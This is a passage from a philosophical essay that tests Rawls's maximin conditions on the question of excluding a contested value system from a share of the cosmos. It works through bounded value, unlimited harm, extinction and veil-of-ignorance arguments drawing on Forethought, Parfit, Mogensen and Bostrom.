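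If everyone else's use is worth 0.1% as much as D's, what either rule recommends for D barely changes. The level of *k* above which maximin excludes a D with a 10% share rises only from 8.9 to 8.99, and the credence needed at *k* = 1 stays at about 0.67. But exclusion now guarantees 0.001 and forgoes 0.0999, about a hundred times as much. The chooser would make the same choice as before, but with a much weaker case that the condition on gains is met.

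A thousandfold gap also makes it less likely that there is any gain to forgo. If only one particular use of resources achieves most of the possible value, D's holders will achieve that value only if they identify the use exactly. A group that devoted its galaxies to the second-best use might do no better than everybody else.

### Bounded value

The best defence of exclusion is to deny step 4. On this view, total value has a ceiling, and additional resources contribute less and less as it gets closer. If a fairly modest future is already near the ceiling, the chooser has little reason to care about the galaxies that D would have used. Rawls's bent utility curve similarly implies that gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little.

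Forethought illustrates the idea with a future it calls Common-sense utopia. At any time a hundred billion people are alive, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They bargain instead of fighting wars, science continues to advance, and Earth becomes a natural paradise again. Suppose we could either have this future for certain or gamble on a better one, with a 0.1% chance of success and a 99.9% chance that humanity soon dies out painlessly. Forethought says that, according to common-sense intuitions, no future would be good enough to justify the gamble.

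If extinction is worth 0 and the better future is worth 1, refusing the gamble means valuing Common-sense utopia at more than 0.001. Refusing it *however good* the better future might be means that value has an upper limit, and that Common-sense utopia reaches at least a thousandth of it. The condition on gains requires much more. Someone who cared very little about anything beyond Common-sense utopia would refuse even a 95% chance of the better future, and so would value Common-sense utopia at more than 0.95. Many people who would refuse a 0.1% chance of the better future might hesitate to refuse a 95% chance.

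A chooser with linear value has the opposite problem. Forethought notes that, because Common-sense utopia takes up only one solar system, linear views favour even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future over a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. With about 10²² star systems within reach, they would still favour the gamble at far smaller odds. Forethought concedes that this can seem fanatical. Linear value also causes trouble in the St Petersburg game, where a prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and the player collects it at the first heads. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who values prizes linearly should pay any price to play. Setting an upper limit on value avoids both results.

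Suppose that value rises in proportion to well-used resources until they reach 1% of the total, and then stops rising. If D is right, everyone else's use of the whole universe is as good as using 1% of it perfectly, which is just enough to reach this ceiling. Excluding D then guarantees a value of 1 instead of 0.01. D could add nothing more, so the condition on gains is fully met. With a smoother curve, excluding D would guarantee nearly the maximum value.

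The second condition holds so completely here that the chooser doesn't need maximin. Exclusion is worth 1 whatever D is like, and no other option can do better, so every sensible rule permits it. The complaint about Gardiner's core cases applies here too, since the condition is most easily satisfied when the decision is easiest to make.

The result also depends heavily on how much everyone else's use is worth if D is right.

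| Worth of others' use compared with D's | Exclusion guarantees, on linear value | Exclusion guarantees, if value stops rising at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a thousandfold gap, the ceiling secures only a tenth of the possible value. If D holds that the worship of its god is the only good thing, exclusion guarantees nothing, with or without a ceiling. Bounded value even makes the loss worse, because D's tenth would have produced only 0.1 on linear value but is more than enough to produce 1 under the ceiling.

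A 1% share is also enough to reach the ceiling, which suggests giving D a smaller share. Suppose D gets 1% and *k* is 20. If D is right, value reaches the ceiling. If D is abhorrent, its holders cancel out the good done with another 20% of the universe, which leaves 0.79, far more than the 0.01 needed to reach the ceiling. Giving D 1% therefore guarantees a value of 1, whereas excluding D guarantees nothing.

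This assumes that we subtract harm from good *before* applying the ceiling. Forethought finds it more natural to count them separately, capping the good at 1 and then subtracting the harm. D's harm is equivalent to 20% of the universe's resources, twenty times the amount needed for good to reach its ceiling. If harm has no ceiling, the total is 1 − 20 = −19, and maximin excludes D while guaranteeing nothing.

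Both methods have uncomfortable implications. If we subtract first, Forethought observes, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them is worth zero, but adding a single Common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. If we count separately, one star system of misery among 10²² can stop an otherwise perfect universe from being mostly great.

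### Objections to bounded value

The ceiling has to be low enough for a modest future to come near it, but not so low that the world may have nearly reached it already. Forethought points out that if the ceiling were that low, the future's huge potential would no longer give us much reason to protect the future. A defender of exclusion can accept this, since it only makes D's galaxies matter less, but it is an odd position for someone worried about how to divide the universe.

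A more serious objection is that bounded value makes our choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. If total value approaches a ceiling, the worth of adding something good depends on how much good there already is, including in ancient societies and on planets we will never see. Discovering that the ancient Egyptians were happier than we thought could then give us a reason to care less about the future, which seems absurd.

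If the rest of the universe contains a great deal of life, a ceiling on total value may also change nothing in practice. A curve that flattens out looks almost straight over a short stretch, and everything we could do in the reachable universe may cover only a very short stretch of it. Suppose total value is *X*/(*X* + 1), where *X* is the amount of good, and that aliens beyond our reach already contribute 1,000 times as much as we possibly could. If D was right, excluding it would still secure only about 1% of what we could have added. Forethought concludes that a person with this kind of bounded view should act very much like someone with a linear one, apart from caring more about losses than gains.

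One could avoid this by putting the ceiling on the *difference* that humanity makes and ignoring the aliens. Forethought objects that such views can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. A person who judges options only by how much of the good humanity contributes can prefer the worse one. This is a serious problem for the case for exclusion, because views of this kind are the ones most likely to justify it.

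The intuition behind Common-sense utopia may also be unreliable. People tend to believe that their lives would be almost ideal if they got the next thing they want, but once they get it, they want something else. Forethought suspects that we make a similar mistake about societies. We are also bad at feeling the difference between a billion happy people and a billion billion. These are reasons to give the intuition less weight but not to dismiss it, since most objections to linear value also rest on intuitions.

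The choice about D raises a different difficulty, because the gain that exclusion forgoes exists only if D is right. In that case, how much the gain matters depends on D's morality, not on the chooser's current one. If D is right and D's morality is linear, a chooser who finds Common-sense utopia good enough is mistaken. This is why the left-hand column of the table is valued on D's terms. The ceiling can therefore support exclusion only if D's own morality has one.

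Rawls's earlier wording does not help, because it refers to what the chooser cares about given a conception of the good. His parties do not know their own conceptions of the good, but they know that they will need liberty and income whatever those conceptions turn out to be. A chooser who is unsure which value systems are right has no similar list of things that are useful under every morality.

Someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded could average the two views. Forethought gives an example with equal credence in three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which is linear. If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three, the average is about 0.53. That person should be indifferent between a guarantee of Common-sense utopia and a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Nearly half the possible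 value then lies above the guaranteed minimum, so it is hard to say that this person cares very little about gains above it. Forethought thinks the most plausible ways of setting a common scale would give the linear view more influence over choices between futures better than extinction, which would make those gains matter even more.

### Aims that a small share can satisfy

Many disputes about D would be easy to settle if D's holders wanted only a little. Suppose they want one galaxy to live in by their own customs and don't mind what happens elsewhere. If D is right, giving them that galaxy achieves everything worth achieving. If D is abhorrent, the loss is one galaxy in 20 billion, plus whatever harm they do there. The worst outcome of including D is then very close to 1 at *k* = 20, and it stays above the 0.01 from excluding D until *k* reaches about 20 billion.

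Here the condition on gains holds almost perfectly, but it supports inclusion. Maximin gives D the galaxy, and the guaranteed minimum is nearly everything, so there is hardly anything more to gain. Excluding a group like this would be hard to defend unless one expected an extraordinary amount of harm from it.

Other aims can never be fully satisfied. Forethought mentions believers who want endless temples and a hobbyist who wants to collect galaxies. A tenth of the universe gives them a tenth of what they want, as in the original table. Some aims can be satisfied for one person but not for a group. A man who wants to be the richest person alive will stop wanting money once he is, but if a thousand people have the same ambition, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

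Some aims concern the universe as a whole. Forethought describes environmentalist views on which the only good outcome may be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Suppose D holds such a view and treats anything less as a total loss. If D is right, exclusion and a 10% share are both worth 0 while others settle the rest. The chooser forgoes no gain by refusing the share, so the earlier wording of the condition holds trivially, but the 2001 wording fails because the guaranteed minimum is worthless. Only control over nearly everything would help D, and compared with that option, exclusion fails on both wordings.

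Most of those who ask for distant galaxies probably won't have modest aims. Forethought discusses an argument that people's selfish desires taper off as they get richer, while their moral or ideological desires keep growing roughly in proportion to their resources. Someone with a trillion stars has no selfish use for another, but could still use it to build another temple. Groups with modest aims will accept a galaxy near home, so those still arguing over the other 20 billion will mostly have these linear aims. Exclusion does worst on the second condition for such groups.

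### Guaranteeing liberties instead of resources

A follower of Rawls could say that all this measures the wrong thing. In the revised edition, Rawls says the case for a satisfactory minimum becomes practically decisive once we accept the priority of liberty, because his parties then do not want to risk their basic liberties for greater economic and social advantages.

On this view, the chooser could give D's holders no distant galaxies and still guarantee them everything that matters most. They could worship, argue, associate and raise their children as they liked. Rawls's theory includes a right to personal property, because citizens need it for their independence, but no natural right to private ownership of the means of production. It would be hard to find a basic liberty that entitled anyone to a billion galaxies. Believers' freedom to build a temple, for example, does not oblige their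 neighbours to supply the materials.

D's holders would need *some* resources, since people cannot use their liberties without a place to live and something to live on. Strictly speaking, this gives D a share, but one solar system might be plenty, and it would reduce everyone else's share by one part in 10²². A chooser worried about what D's holders might do there could forbid them to harm others, as any state does.

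The reply works if the question is how to treat the people who hold D. Free citizens with a secure and decent life have a satisfactory minimum on either of Rawls's wordings, even if their hopes for the cosmos fail. But the single chooser asked how well the whole future would go, and that does not depend only on the liberties of the present holders. If D is right, most of the good that exclusion prevents would have come from galaxies that nobody has reached yet, and perhaps from people who will now never exist. Leaving such people out does not take away their liberties, but a chooser who accepts linear value will still count their absence as nearly all of the loss.

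## The third condition: whether the rejected options have unacceptable worst outcomes

Someone may care a great deal about the good that D could do and still refuse to risk the harm. Rawls's condition on worst outcomes concerns this risk, and it is the condition his 2001 rule depends on most.

The third condition depends on how far the worst outcome of a rejected option falls below the guaranteed level. At *k* = 20, exclusion guarantees 0.01 and the worst outcome of inclusion is −1.1. The gap of 1.11 is larger than the difference between an empty universe and a perfect one. At *k* = 9, just above the threshold of 8.9, maximin still excludes D, but the worst outcome of inclusion is 0 and the gap is only 0.01. Few people would find it intolerable to get nothing instead of a hundredth of what was possible. The gap grows with *k* and reaches 1 at *k* = 18.9.

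A wide gap does not by itself make an outcome intolerable. Rawls denies that liberty of conscience has a rate of exchange with other interests, at which enough of them would make up for less of it. He thinks that parties who risked the religious freedom of minorities in the hope of belonging to the majority would show that they did not understand what a religious conviction is. The number *k* is a rate of exchange of the kind he rejects. At *k* = 20, twenty galaxies put to the best use make up for one galaxy of D's cruelty. A person who found that cruelty intolerable in Rawls's sense would refuse to name any number.

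### What could go wrong either way

The most obvious disaster is that D's holders use their tenth of the universe, about two billion galaxies, to cause suffering. This possibility counts only if it is realistic, which requires some evidence that they would do it.

They might also use their share to seize the rest. Forethought describes how a temporary advantage can become permanent. A dictator secure for only ten years could use that time to find ways of staying in power for another twenty. If artificial general intelligence arrived during those twenty years, the dictator could use it to rule indefinitely. A group with two billion galaxies might attempt something similar on a larger scale.

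If D's holders took everything, the outcome would be −20 at *k* = 20 and −1 at *k* = 1. Maximin would then exclude D even at *k* = 1, where it previously gave D a tenth. Giving D a smaller share would not help if a small base was enough for conquest. Even a harmless D would fail the test, because a wasted universe is worth 0 and exclusion guarantees 0.01.

How seriously to take this depends partly on whether star systems are easier to defend than to capture, as Forethought thinks plausible. If they are, D's holders could not conquer their neighbours, but nor could their neighbours rescue anyone inside D's territory. An opponent of inclusion may fear that D's holders will conquer others or that no one will be able to intervene in their territory, but evidence that makes one of these more likely makes the other less likely.

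Exclusion also has a bad worst outcome, rated 0.01 in the earlier table, in which nearly everything that mattered if D is right is permanently lost. This figure leaves out the treatment of D's holders. Refusing people galaxies does not take away their basic liberties, but enforcing the refusal might. A single escaping ship could found a new civilisation, so the authorities might watch D's holders and confine them for as long as unclaimed galaxies remained within reach. Rawls would count such treatment of a minority as intolerable.

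D's holders might also fight. At *k* = 20, exclusion no longer guarantees even 0.01 if they could take more than about 4.7% of the universe by force. If they captured half and D was abhorrent, their half would be worth −10 and the other half 0.5, for a total of −9.5. The table below shows how these possibilities change the worst outcomes at *k* = 20.

| What D's holders might do | Worst outcome of excluding D | Worst outcome of including D | Maximin's choice |
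|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to whatever they are given | 0.01 | −1.1 | Exclude |
| Seize everything if included | 0.01 | −20 | Exclude |
| Seize half if excluded | −9.5 | −1.1 | Include |
| Seize everything if included, half if excluded | −9.5 | −20 | Exclude |
| Seize everything in either case | −20 | −20 | Tie |

The table rightly includes the danger of refusing D a share, because giving a violent group a share is sometimes safer than refusing it. The third row will still seem perverse to some people, since D gets a share because it would be dangerous without one. Groups that expected choosers to follow maximin would also have an incentive to look as dangerous as possible.

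### When no option is safe

In the fourth row, exclusion has the better worst outcome by more than 10, so maximin firmly recommends it. But neither option has an acceptable minimum, because even exclusion's worst outcome, −9.5, is far worse than an empty universe. The case would easily meet the condition if all that mattered were being "significantly below the guaranteeable level", but it does not fit the reasoning behind the condition.

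Rawls's parties refuse to gamble with basic liberties because they have "a readily available and satisfactory alternative". Rawls accepts that in other situations there is "no way to avoid putting our basic freedoms in jeopardy", and says only that the original position is not one of them. He goes further in a footnote, where he says that if the parties could not expect to honour any of the principles on offer, nobody could make an agreement in good faith, and the original position would not be a well-posed problem. So the acceptable option comes from the way Rawls sets up the choice rather than from maximin.

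A medical example shows why the acceptable option matters so much. Suppose a patient will die without surgery and can choose between two operations. The first kills half of all patients, painlessly. The second kills one patient in a hundred, after an hour of pain. Everyone who survives recovers completely. Maximin selects the first operation because its worst outcome is slightly better, even though it is fifty times as likely to kill. If a harmless pill that cured nearly everything were also available, the patient could take it without asking about the death rates, but without the pill, those rates are what the patient most needs to know.

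The same is true in the fourth row. If exclusion would lead to war half the time, and D's holders would break a treaty one time in a thousand, almost anyone would prefer the treaty. Maximin would still favour exclusion, because a broken treaty would be about twice as bad as a war.

A chooser facing the fourth row has reason to look for a better option, perhaps a share that D's holders could keep only if they admitted inspectors. Whether such an option exists depends on technology and on what D's holders would accept. In the first two rows, exclusion does guarantee a hundredth of the possible value, but that is hard to call satisfactory.

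### Limited goods and unlimited harms

Suppose that, whichever morality is correct, one flourishing civilisation is enough to get close to a ceiling on good. Excluding D then guarantees nearly all the possible value. Suppose also that harm has no such ceiling. If D is abhorrent, including it could then mean 10²¹ star systems full of suffering. If the ceiling is 1 and a hell in one star system has a value of −1, the worst outcome of including D is about −10²¹.

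The conditions on gains and on worst outcomes both hold here about as fully as they could. As with Rawls's bent curve, even slight doubt about the probabilities gives a chooser in this position a good case for maximin.

The case depends entirely on whether D is harmful. Forethought notes that if value has a ceiling, dividing resources among groups should lose very little value, provided that a significant part goes to something good. If D's holders merely wasted 99% of the universe on temples to a nonexistent god, the remaining 1% would still contain 10²⁰ star systems, far more than anyone would need to reach the ceiling. Excluding a harmless D would therefore gain almost nothing. Forethought adds that this holds only if the other groups do not produce bads. If they do, and badness has no limit, the future as a whole is probably worse than nothing.

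So under a ceiling, the chooser needs evidence that D is cruel, not merely that D is mistaken. If D is cruel, no share is small enough to be safe, because a hell in one solar system could cancel out all the good in the universe.

### Why harm might have no limit

Forethought supports the claim that badness has no limit by describing a future it calls Common-sense Infernotopia, in which someone uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings alive for a very long time in excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is on its way, and a decision-maker can either let it happen or build a powerful new technology. The technology will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the hell ten times as large.

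If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, so the chance of a painless end must be above 90%. (The paper also uses a cut-off of 0.1 but applies it to the chance of a painless end, which seems to be a slip.) Forethought finds this way of valuing hells fairly plausible. It also seems that any hell, however bad, could be made twice as bad by making it much bigger.

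Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agrees that the badness of suffering has no upper limit, since more suffering in wretched lives never comes to matter less. But he rejects combining this view with an upper limit on the total value of good lives. Such a limit is one way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large population with very good lives would be worse than some much larger population whose lives were barely worth living. Parfit grants that suffering and happiness differ in some ways, but he does not think we can plausibly restrict the limit to good lives. He therefore gives up the limit altogether, and with it the strongest case for excluding D.

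Some arithmetic supports his suspicion. Suppose the total value of good can't exceed 1, and a galaxy contains good worth 0.99 and suffering that subtracts 0.01. The galaxy is worth 0.98, which is excellent. A hundred such galaxies contain good worth at most 1 and suffering that subtracts 1, so their total value is at most 0. The total value of a thousand is at most −9. Anyone who accepts a ceiling on good but not on suffering has to say that adding more galaxies like the first can turn a wonderful universe into a terrible one.

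Parfit prefers a view on which some goods are *lexically* better than others, meaning that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower, even though more of the lower good always adds value. He mentions that things can be lexically worse in a similar sense. An opponent of D could use this idea to argue that no number of pleasant lives makes up for torture, which is close to what Rawls means by intolerable. The condition on worst outcomes would then hold without a ceiling on good. But extra good would keep its full value wherever torture was not at stake, so the condition on gains would no longer hold automatically.

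### A chance of one in 10²²

Excluding D does not deal with the danger that everyone else, or their descendants, might also create a hell. Forethought uses this kind of possibility to show where a ceiling on good alone leads. Suppose humanity survives, and let *q* be the chance that it fills all 10²² star systems with suffering. Every other future is worth at most 1. The expected value of survival is then at most

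(1 − *q*) − 10²²*q*,

which is negative once *q* is greater than about 1 in 10²². This is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row with a fair coin. Painless extinction is worth 0, so anyone who thought the chance of the worst future was higher than that would have to regard human survival as bad in expectation.

Nobody could reasonably be confident that the chance is so low. Forethought itself expects that some future actors may try to maximise the bad, though far fewer than will try to maximise the good. Even a one in a trillion chance of such people gaining control of everything would be ten billion times the threshold. Making each hell a million times less bad would raise the threshold to only 1 in 10¹⁶.

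Forethought does not recommend extinction, but anyone who relies on the ceiling to exclude D has to answer this argument. Excluding D might lower the chance of the worst future, perhaps from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the chance would still be far above 1 in 10²². By that person's own values, whether anyone should have the universe at all would matter more than the choice between D and its rivals.

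Replacing expected value with maximin does not help by itself. If every way of surviving could lead to something worse than an empty universe, and painless extinction would certainly lead to an empty one, maximin would select extinction however unlikely the bad futures were, even with no ceiling on good. But Rawls's conditions would rule out this use of maximin, because an empty universe is far from satisfactory and a chooser would care very much about the gains above it. A chooser who followed those conditions would therefore have no maximin argument for extinction, but anyone who returned to expected value would face the one in 10²² again.

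### Caution and extinction

Much milder assumptions can lead to a similar conclusion. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines a model by Richard Pettigrew that sets no upper limit on value and measures it in years of life at a very high level of welfare.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
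| Extinction within this century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Mediocre, or good but short | Nearly 99 in 100 | 10¹¹ |
| Long and very happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

The long happy future is as good as the long miserable one is bad and a hundred times as likely, so expected value favours survival. Pettigrew instead uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for caution. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance, an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

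Squaring cuts the weight of the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one. Extinction then has the higher value. Raising the chances to any power above about 1.38 gives the same result, so a person needs only moderate caution to prefer extinction in this model.

One of Mogensen's two replies is that extinction is also a gamble. Animals would survive many of the events that could kill every human, and another species or a misaligned artificial intelligence might later control our part of the universe. Human values are at least easier to predict than those of whatever might replace us.

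His other reply concerns the value of everything that our choices cannot affect, such as life in distant galaxies. Suppose you can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. Under Buchak's rule with squared chances, the gamble is worth 1.75, so you should take the certain 2. Now suppose you are unsure how much welfare already exists, with a 20% chance that it is 0, a 60% chance that it is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The world is now worth 5.4 if you take the certain gain and 5.57 if you gamble. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the safe option risky too, which reduces its advantage. Mogensen shows that with enough uncertainty about life elsewhere, survival can be the better option in Pettigrew's model even when the power is as high as 21.

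This second reply does not work for maximin. In the small example, the worst case has no welfare elsewhere, so the certain gain leads to a world worth at least 2, and the gamble leads to a world worth at least 1. The certain gain is therefore still the maximin choice. Misery on distant planets lowers the worst outcome of every option by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking.

Mogensen's first reply does affect maximin. If our successors might fill the universe with suffering, extinction could end as badly as survival. A person following maximin would then have no reason to prefer extinction, and might have no reason to prefer any other option either.

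### Worst cases that every option shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this kind of problem in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). No action can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. Every action therefore has imminent extinction among its possible outcomes. Under maximin, we should choose whatever would be best if extinction were imminent, so we should stop saving for retirement and hold a party. Bostrom considers this implausible and instead recommends maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

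Bostrom's objection affects only some decisions about D. If the vacuum might collapse before anyone reaches another galaxy, the worst outcome of exclusion falls from 0.01 to 0. Inclusion can also end at 0, and its worst outcome is below 0 only when *k* is above 9. At *k* = 20, maximin excludes D as before. At *k* = 1 the options tie, apart from any difference in how pleasantly people would spend their last day, so maximin no longer provides a serious reason to give D its tenth. When D could do something far worse than extinction, extinction is not the worst case and the objection no longer applies. It applies again if something equally terrible could happen under both options, as in the last row of the table about seizure.

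One could repair maximin by ignoring outcomes that all the options share, or by comparing the next-worst outcomes whenever the worst ones tie. We can test both repairs on an example from Forethought. Governments must decide whether to form a strong world government, which would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. The expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, but maximin favours forming it, because 0.95 is better than extinction. The next table adds vacuum collapse, which no government could prevent.

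| Option | The vacuum collapses | Terrorists would succeed unless stopped | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| World government | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. It is absurd that a remote danger the governments can do nothing about should make them indifferent to one they can prevent.

We could ignore shared outcomes in two ways. One is to cross out extinction wherever it appears, since both options can end in it. This leaves 1 without the world government and 0.95 with it, so we would reject the world government, but only because we had ignored the terrorists it was meant to stop. The better way is to cross out only the column in which both options have the same result. Maximin then favours the world government, as it did before we added the vacuum.

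We face the same choice of methods when we compare next-worst outcomes. If we list each value only once, the next-worst outcomes are 1 and 0.95, and we reject the world government. If we compare the options column by column, from the worst entry upwards, "no world government" has a second 0 and loses. So both repairs work here if we apply them to circumstances rather than to a bare list of possible results. They restore maximin's verdict, but that verdict may not be right, since the governments know that the risk is 1% and so have little reason to use maximin.

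The repairs work less well for D. Suppose D is abhorrent and its holders might seize everything in any of three circumstances: whatever we do, only if we exclude them, or only if we include them. If we cross out the first circumstance, each option still has a possible outcome of −20, because they might revolt if excluded or break the treaty if included, so maximin still doesn't favor either option.

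Comparing next-worst outcomes breaks the tie. At *k* = 20, each option has two entries of −20. The next entry is 0.01 for exclusion, if D is right, and −1.1 for inclusion, if D's holders keep the peace and use their tenth to do harm. The rule therefore excludes D. But someone might list a revolt by the excluded holders as two circumstances, open attack and sabotage. Exclusion then has three entries of −20 and inclusion has only two, so the rule includes D, even though nothing about D or the danger has changed.

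The rule also needs the worst outcomes to be exactly equal. If a broken treaty would be worth −20 and a successful revolt −20.001, maximin would choose inclusion because of the 0.001 difference, and the rule would never compare the next-worst outcomes. Nobody could estimate such values precisely enough to justify the choice. A chooser would have a much better reason to favour one option if it made the seizure less likely, but neither repair takes that likelihood into account.

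## The conditions when each party represents an unknown value system

So far, a single chooser has asked how badly the whole future could go. On the veil reading, each party instead asks how badly its own unknown value system could fare, which is closer to the choice Rawls had in mind.

### Why the parties refuse to gamble

Rawls illustrates his argument with liberty of conscience, the freedom to live by one's own convictions. The parties assume that they have religious, moral and philosophical obligations which they must stay free to honour, but they do not know what these are or whether most people in their society share them. They could adopt a principle that lets the dominant religion suppress the others. Rawls thinks that parties who take their convictions seriously would not gamble on such a principle, even if each of them would probably belong to the majority.

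The possible gains are also of the wrong kind, since people who regard their religious duties as absolute will not neglect them for more money. *The original position*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, compares the worst case under Rawls's principles, reduced utility, with the worst case under utilitarianism, religious persecution.

Rawls allows that a sect may sensibly accept less liberty if protest would only bring harsher repression. But his parties cannot reason this way, because they do not know which doctrines are strong and which are weak.

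Some sects believe that divine law forbids any compromise with unbelievers. Rawls argues only that if people of different faiths can agree on any principle, it must be equal liberty, because nobody can expect others to accept less. He does not try to refute the sects, and he leaves open whether people of different faiths can agree at all.

### From liberty of conscience to galaxies

Suppose ten parties represent ten value systems and must choose between two principles. The first gives every system a protected tenth of the reachable universe, and the second lets the dominant system take everything. The worst outcome is a tenth under the first principle and nothing under the second, so maximin favours the first, and a tenth is the guaranteeable level.

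The parties can make this comparison without putting different moralities on a common scale. Rawls doubts that it makes sense to average the satisfactions of people with opposed aims, since a way of life may be worth a great deal to the person who leads it and nothing to someone else. His parties instead compare primary goods, such as liberties and income, which help people pursue almost any aim. For value systems, galaxies are a rough equivalent of primary goods, though a system's share of them is a poor measure of how it fares if its holders care about what happens outside that share.

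But an argument for liberty of conscience does not by itself justify giving each group a share of distant galaxies. Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. A poor sect and a rich one can have the same freedom of worship, but it is worth more to the rich one, which can do more with it. On this view, a group that receives no distant galaxies keeps its liberty, but that liberty is worth less. Rawls deals with inequalities of that kind through the difference principle, which he does not defend by maximin.

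Freedom of worship does not entitle a religion's followers to the materials for endless temples, even if the religion demands them. So the argument about conscience strongly supports only a share big enough for a group to live by its convictions somewhere. A tenth of the reachable universe, which is two billion galaxies, would be more than enough for that.

Giving each system a share also rewards splitting, since a religion that broke into five denominations could claim five shares. Rawls lists churches and other associations as possible parties to the original position, but he chooses persons who care about their descendants as the parties. If shares went to persons, a religion would gain nothing by splitting, but a system with few holders would receive very little.

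### Three value systems behind the veil

The condition on probabilities holds because the veil hides which system each party represents and how powerful each system is. The veil also prevents the parties from using threats. Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite about two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather neither play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method of fair division gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks this result is clearly wrong, because the power to intimidate people does not give anyone a claim of justice. The single chooser sometimes had to give D a share because its holders would fight without one. Parties behind the veil could not make that threat, since none of them would know whether they represented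 the system whose holders would fight.

Whether the condition on gains holds depends on the value system. The next table shows how good each outcome is by that system's own aims, on a scale where the best possible outcome is 1.

| What the system's holders want | Nothing | A protected tenth | Everything | Do gains above a tenth matter little? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy to live in | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
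| As many temples as possible | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| As many victims as possible | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | No |

The first system meets the conditions on gains and on worst outcomes, because its holders get everything they want from a tenth share and nothing if they are excluded.

The second system fails the condition on gains, because its holders are guaranteed a tenth but could use ten times as much. (Holders who wanted all or nothing would not even value the tenth.) If each of the ten systems were equally likely to be dominant, letting the winner take everything would still give a party a tenth on average, no more than sharing would. But if 60% of people held the dominant system and each party represented a randomly chosen person, a party that wanted temples would get 60% of everything on average from the gamble. Rawls's parties refuse such gambles because extra advantages cannot make up for an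 unequal liberty. A temple-builder cannot dismiss extra galaxies that way, because the religion requires them.

No party knows which row of the table it is in, so it cannot assume a tenth will be enough. Rawls has his parties assume they want more primary goods, reasoning that anyone who turns out not to want them can decline them. This assumption makes sense when the parties are deciding what to ask for, but it makes the condition on gains harder to satisfy.

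Trade could help. Rawls's parties start from an equal division and then allow inequalities that make everyone better off. If nine of the ten systems required only one galaxy each, their holders could sell the rest to the temple-builders, who would end up with all but nine of the 20 billion galaxies. The holders of every system would then have nearly all they wanted, and the condition on gains would hold for all ten systems. If the holders of several systems wanted as many galaxies as they could get, trade would achieve much less.

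The cruel system fails the condition for the same reason as the temple-builders, but it also makes the guarantee unsatisfactory for others. If *k* is 20, a party whose system abhors suffering gains at most 0.1 from its own tenth and loses 2 from the cruel tenth. If the other eight tenths add nothing, the total is −1.9. Letting the dominant system take everything has a worse minimum, −20, because the cruel system might win. So maximin favours the protected shares, but −1.9 is not a satisfactory minimum.

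The parties could instead adopt a third principle, which protects everyone's share but forbids using a share to harm others. The cruel system then gets nothing its holders want, which has a value of 0. Since 0 is better than −1.9 or −20, maximin selects the third principle. The cruel system still has everything to gain under this principle, so the condition on gains fails completely for the party that represents it.

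Rawls's argument leads to a similar result without comparing moralities on a scale. His parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they must be prepared to live under their principles in any generation, including as somebody's victim. Rawls also argues that nobody would propose a racist principle without knowing their own race, and says we could call explicit racist doctrines a means of suppression rather than moral conceptions. A principle that let one group torment another would fail for the same reason. But this argument works only if someone represents the victims, and ten parties who spoke only for ten value systems would leave them out.

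### Whether the parties could keep the agreement

If the division is permanent, the strains of commitment (the difficulty of keeping an agreement when things turn out badly) are severe. In his 2001 book, Rawls adds that people must apply the principles willingly throughout their lives. They cannot plead ignorance or surprise, because the parties knew what might happen.

People who wanted one galaxy could easily keep an agreement to protected shares. The temple-builders would find it harder, because they would have to watch nine tenths of the universe go to uses they considered worthless. Rawls discusses a model by R. Howe and J. Roemer that suggests why they might accept it anyway. In the model, groups can withdraw from an agreement once the veil has lifted and enter a new lottery. People who do not mind risk will want to withdraw if they have less than the average share, because they expect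 to receive the average in the new lottery. Under equal shares nobody has less than the average, so even temple-builders who did not mind risk would have no reason to want a new lottery, though they might still want a war that they expected to win.

The cruel system is much harder to accommodate. If the agreement forbids harm, those who hold the cruel system must give up the only thing they value. If it permits harm, people who abhor suffering must accept two billion galaxies of torture. Given its own values, neither side could honour the agreement the other prefers. Rawls admits that the original position is not well posed in such a case.

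Rawls avoids this problem because his parties represent people, who can revise their final aims and who care above all about remaining free to do so. A cruel person can obey a law against cruelty and may eventually stop being cruel. But a value system with different ultimate aims would be a different value system. If the parties represent the holders of value systems, they can agree to shares that nobody may use to do harm. Parties that represent the aims themselves may be unable to agree on anything if one set of aims is cruel.

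### Groups that would exclude everyone else
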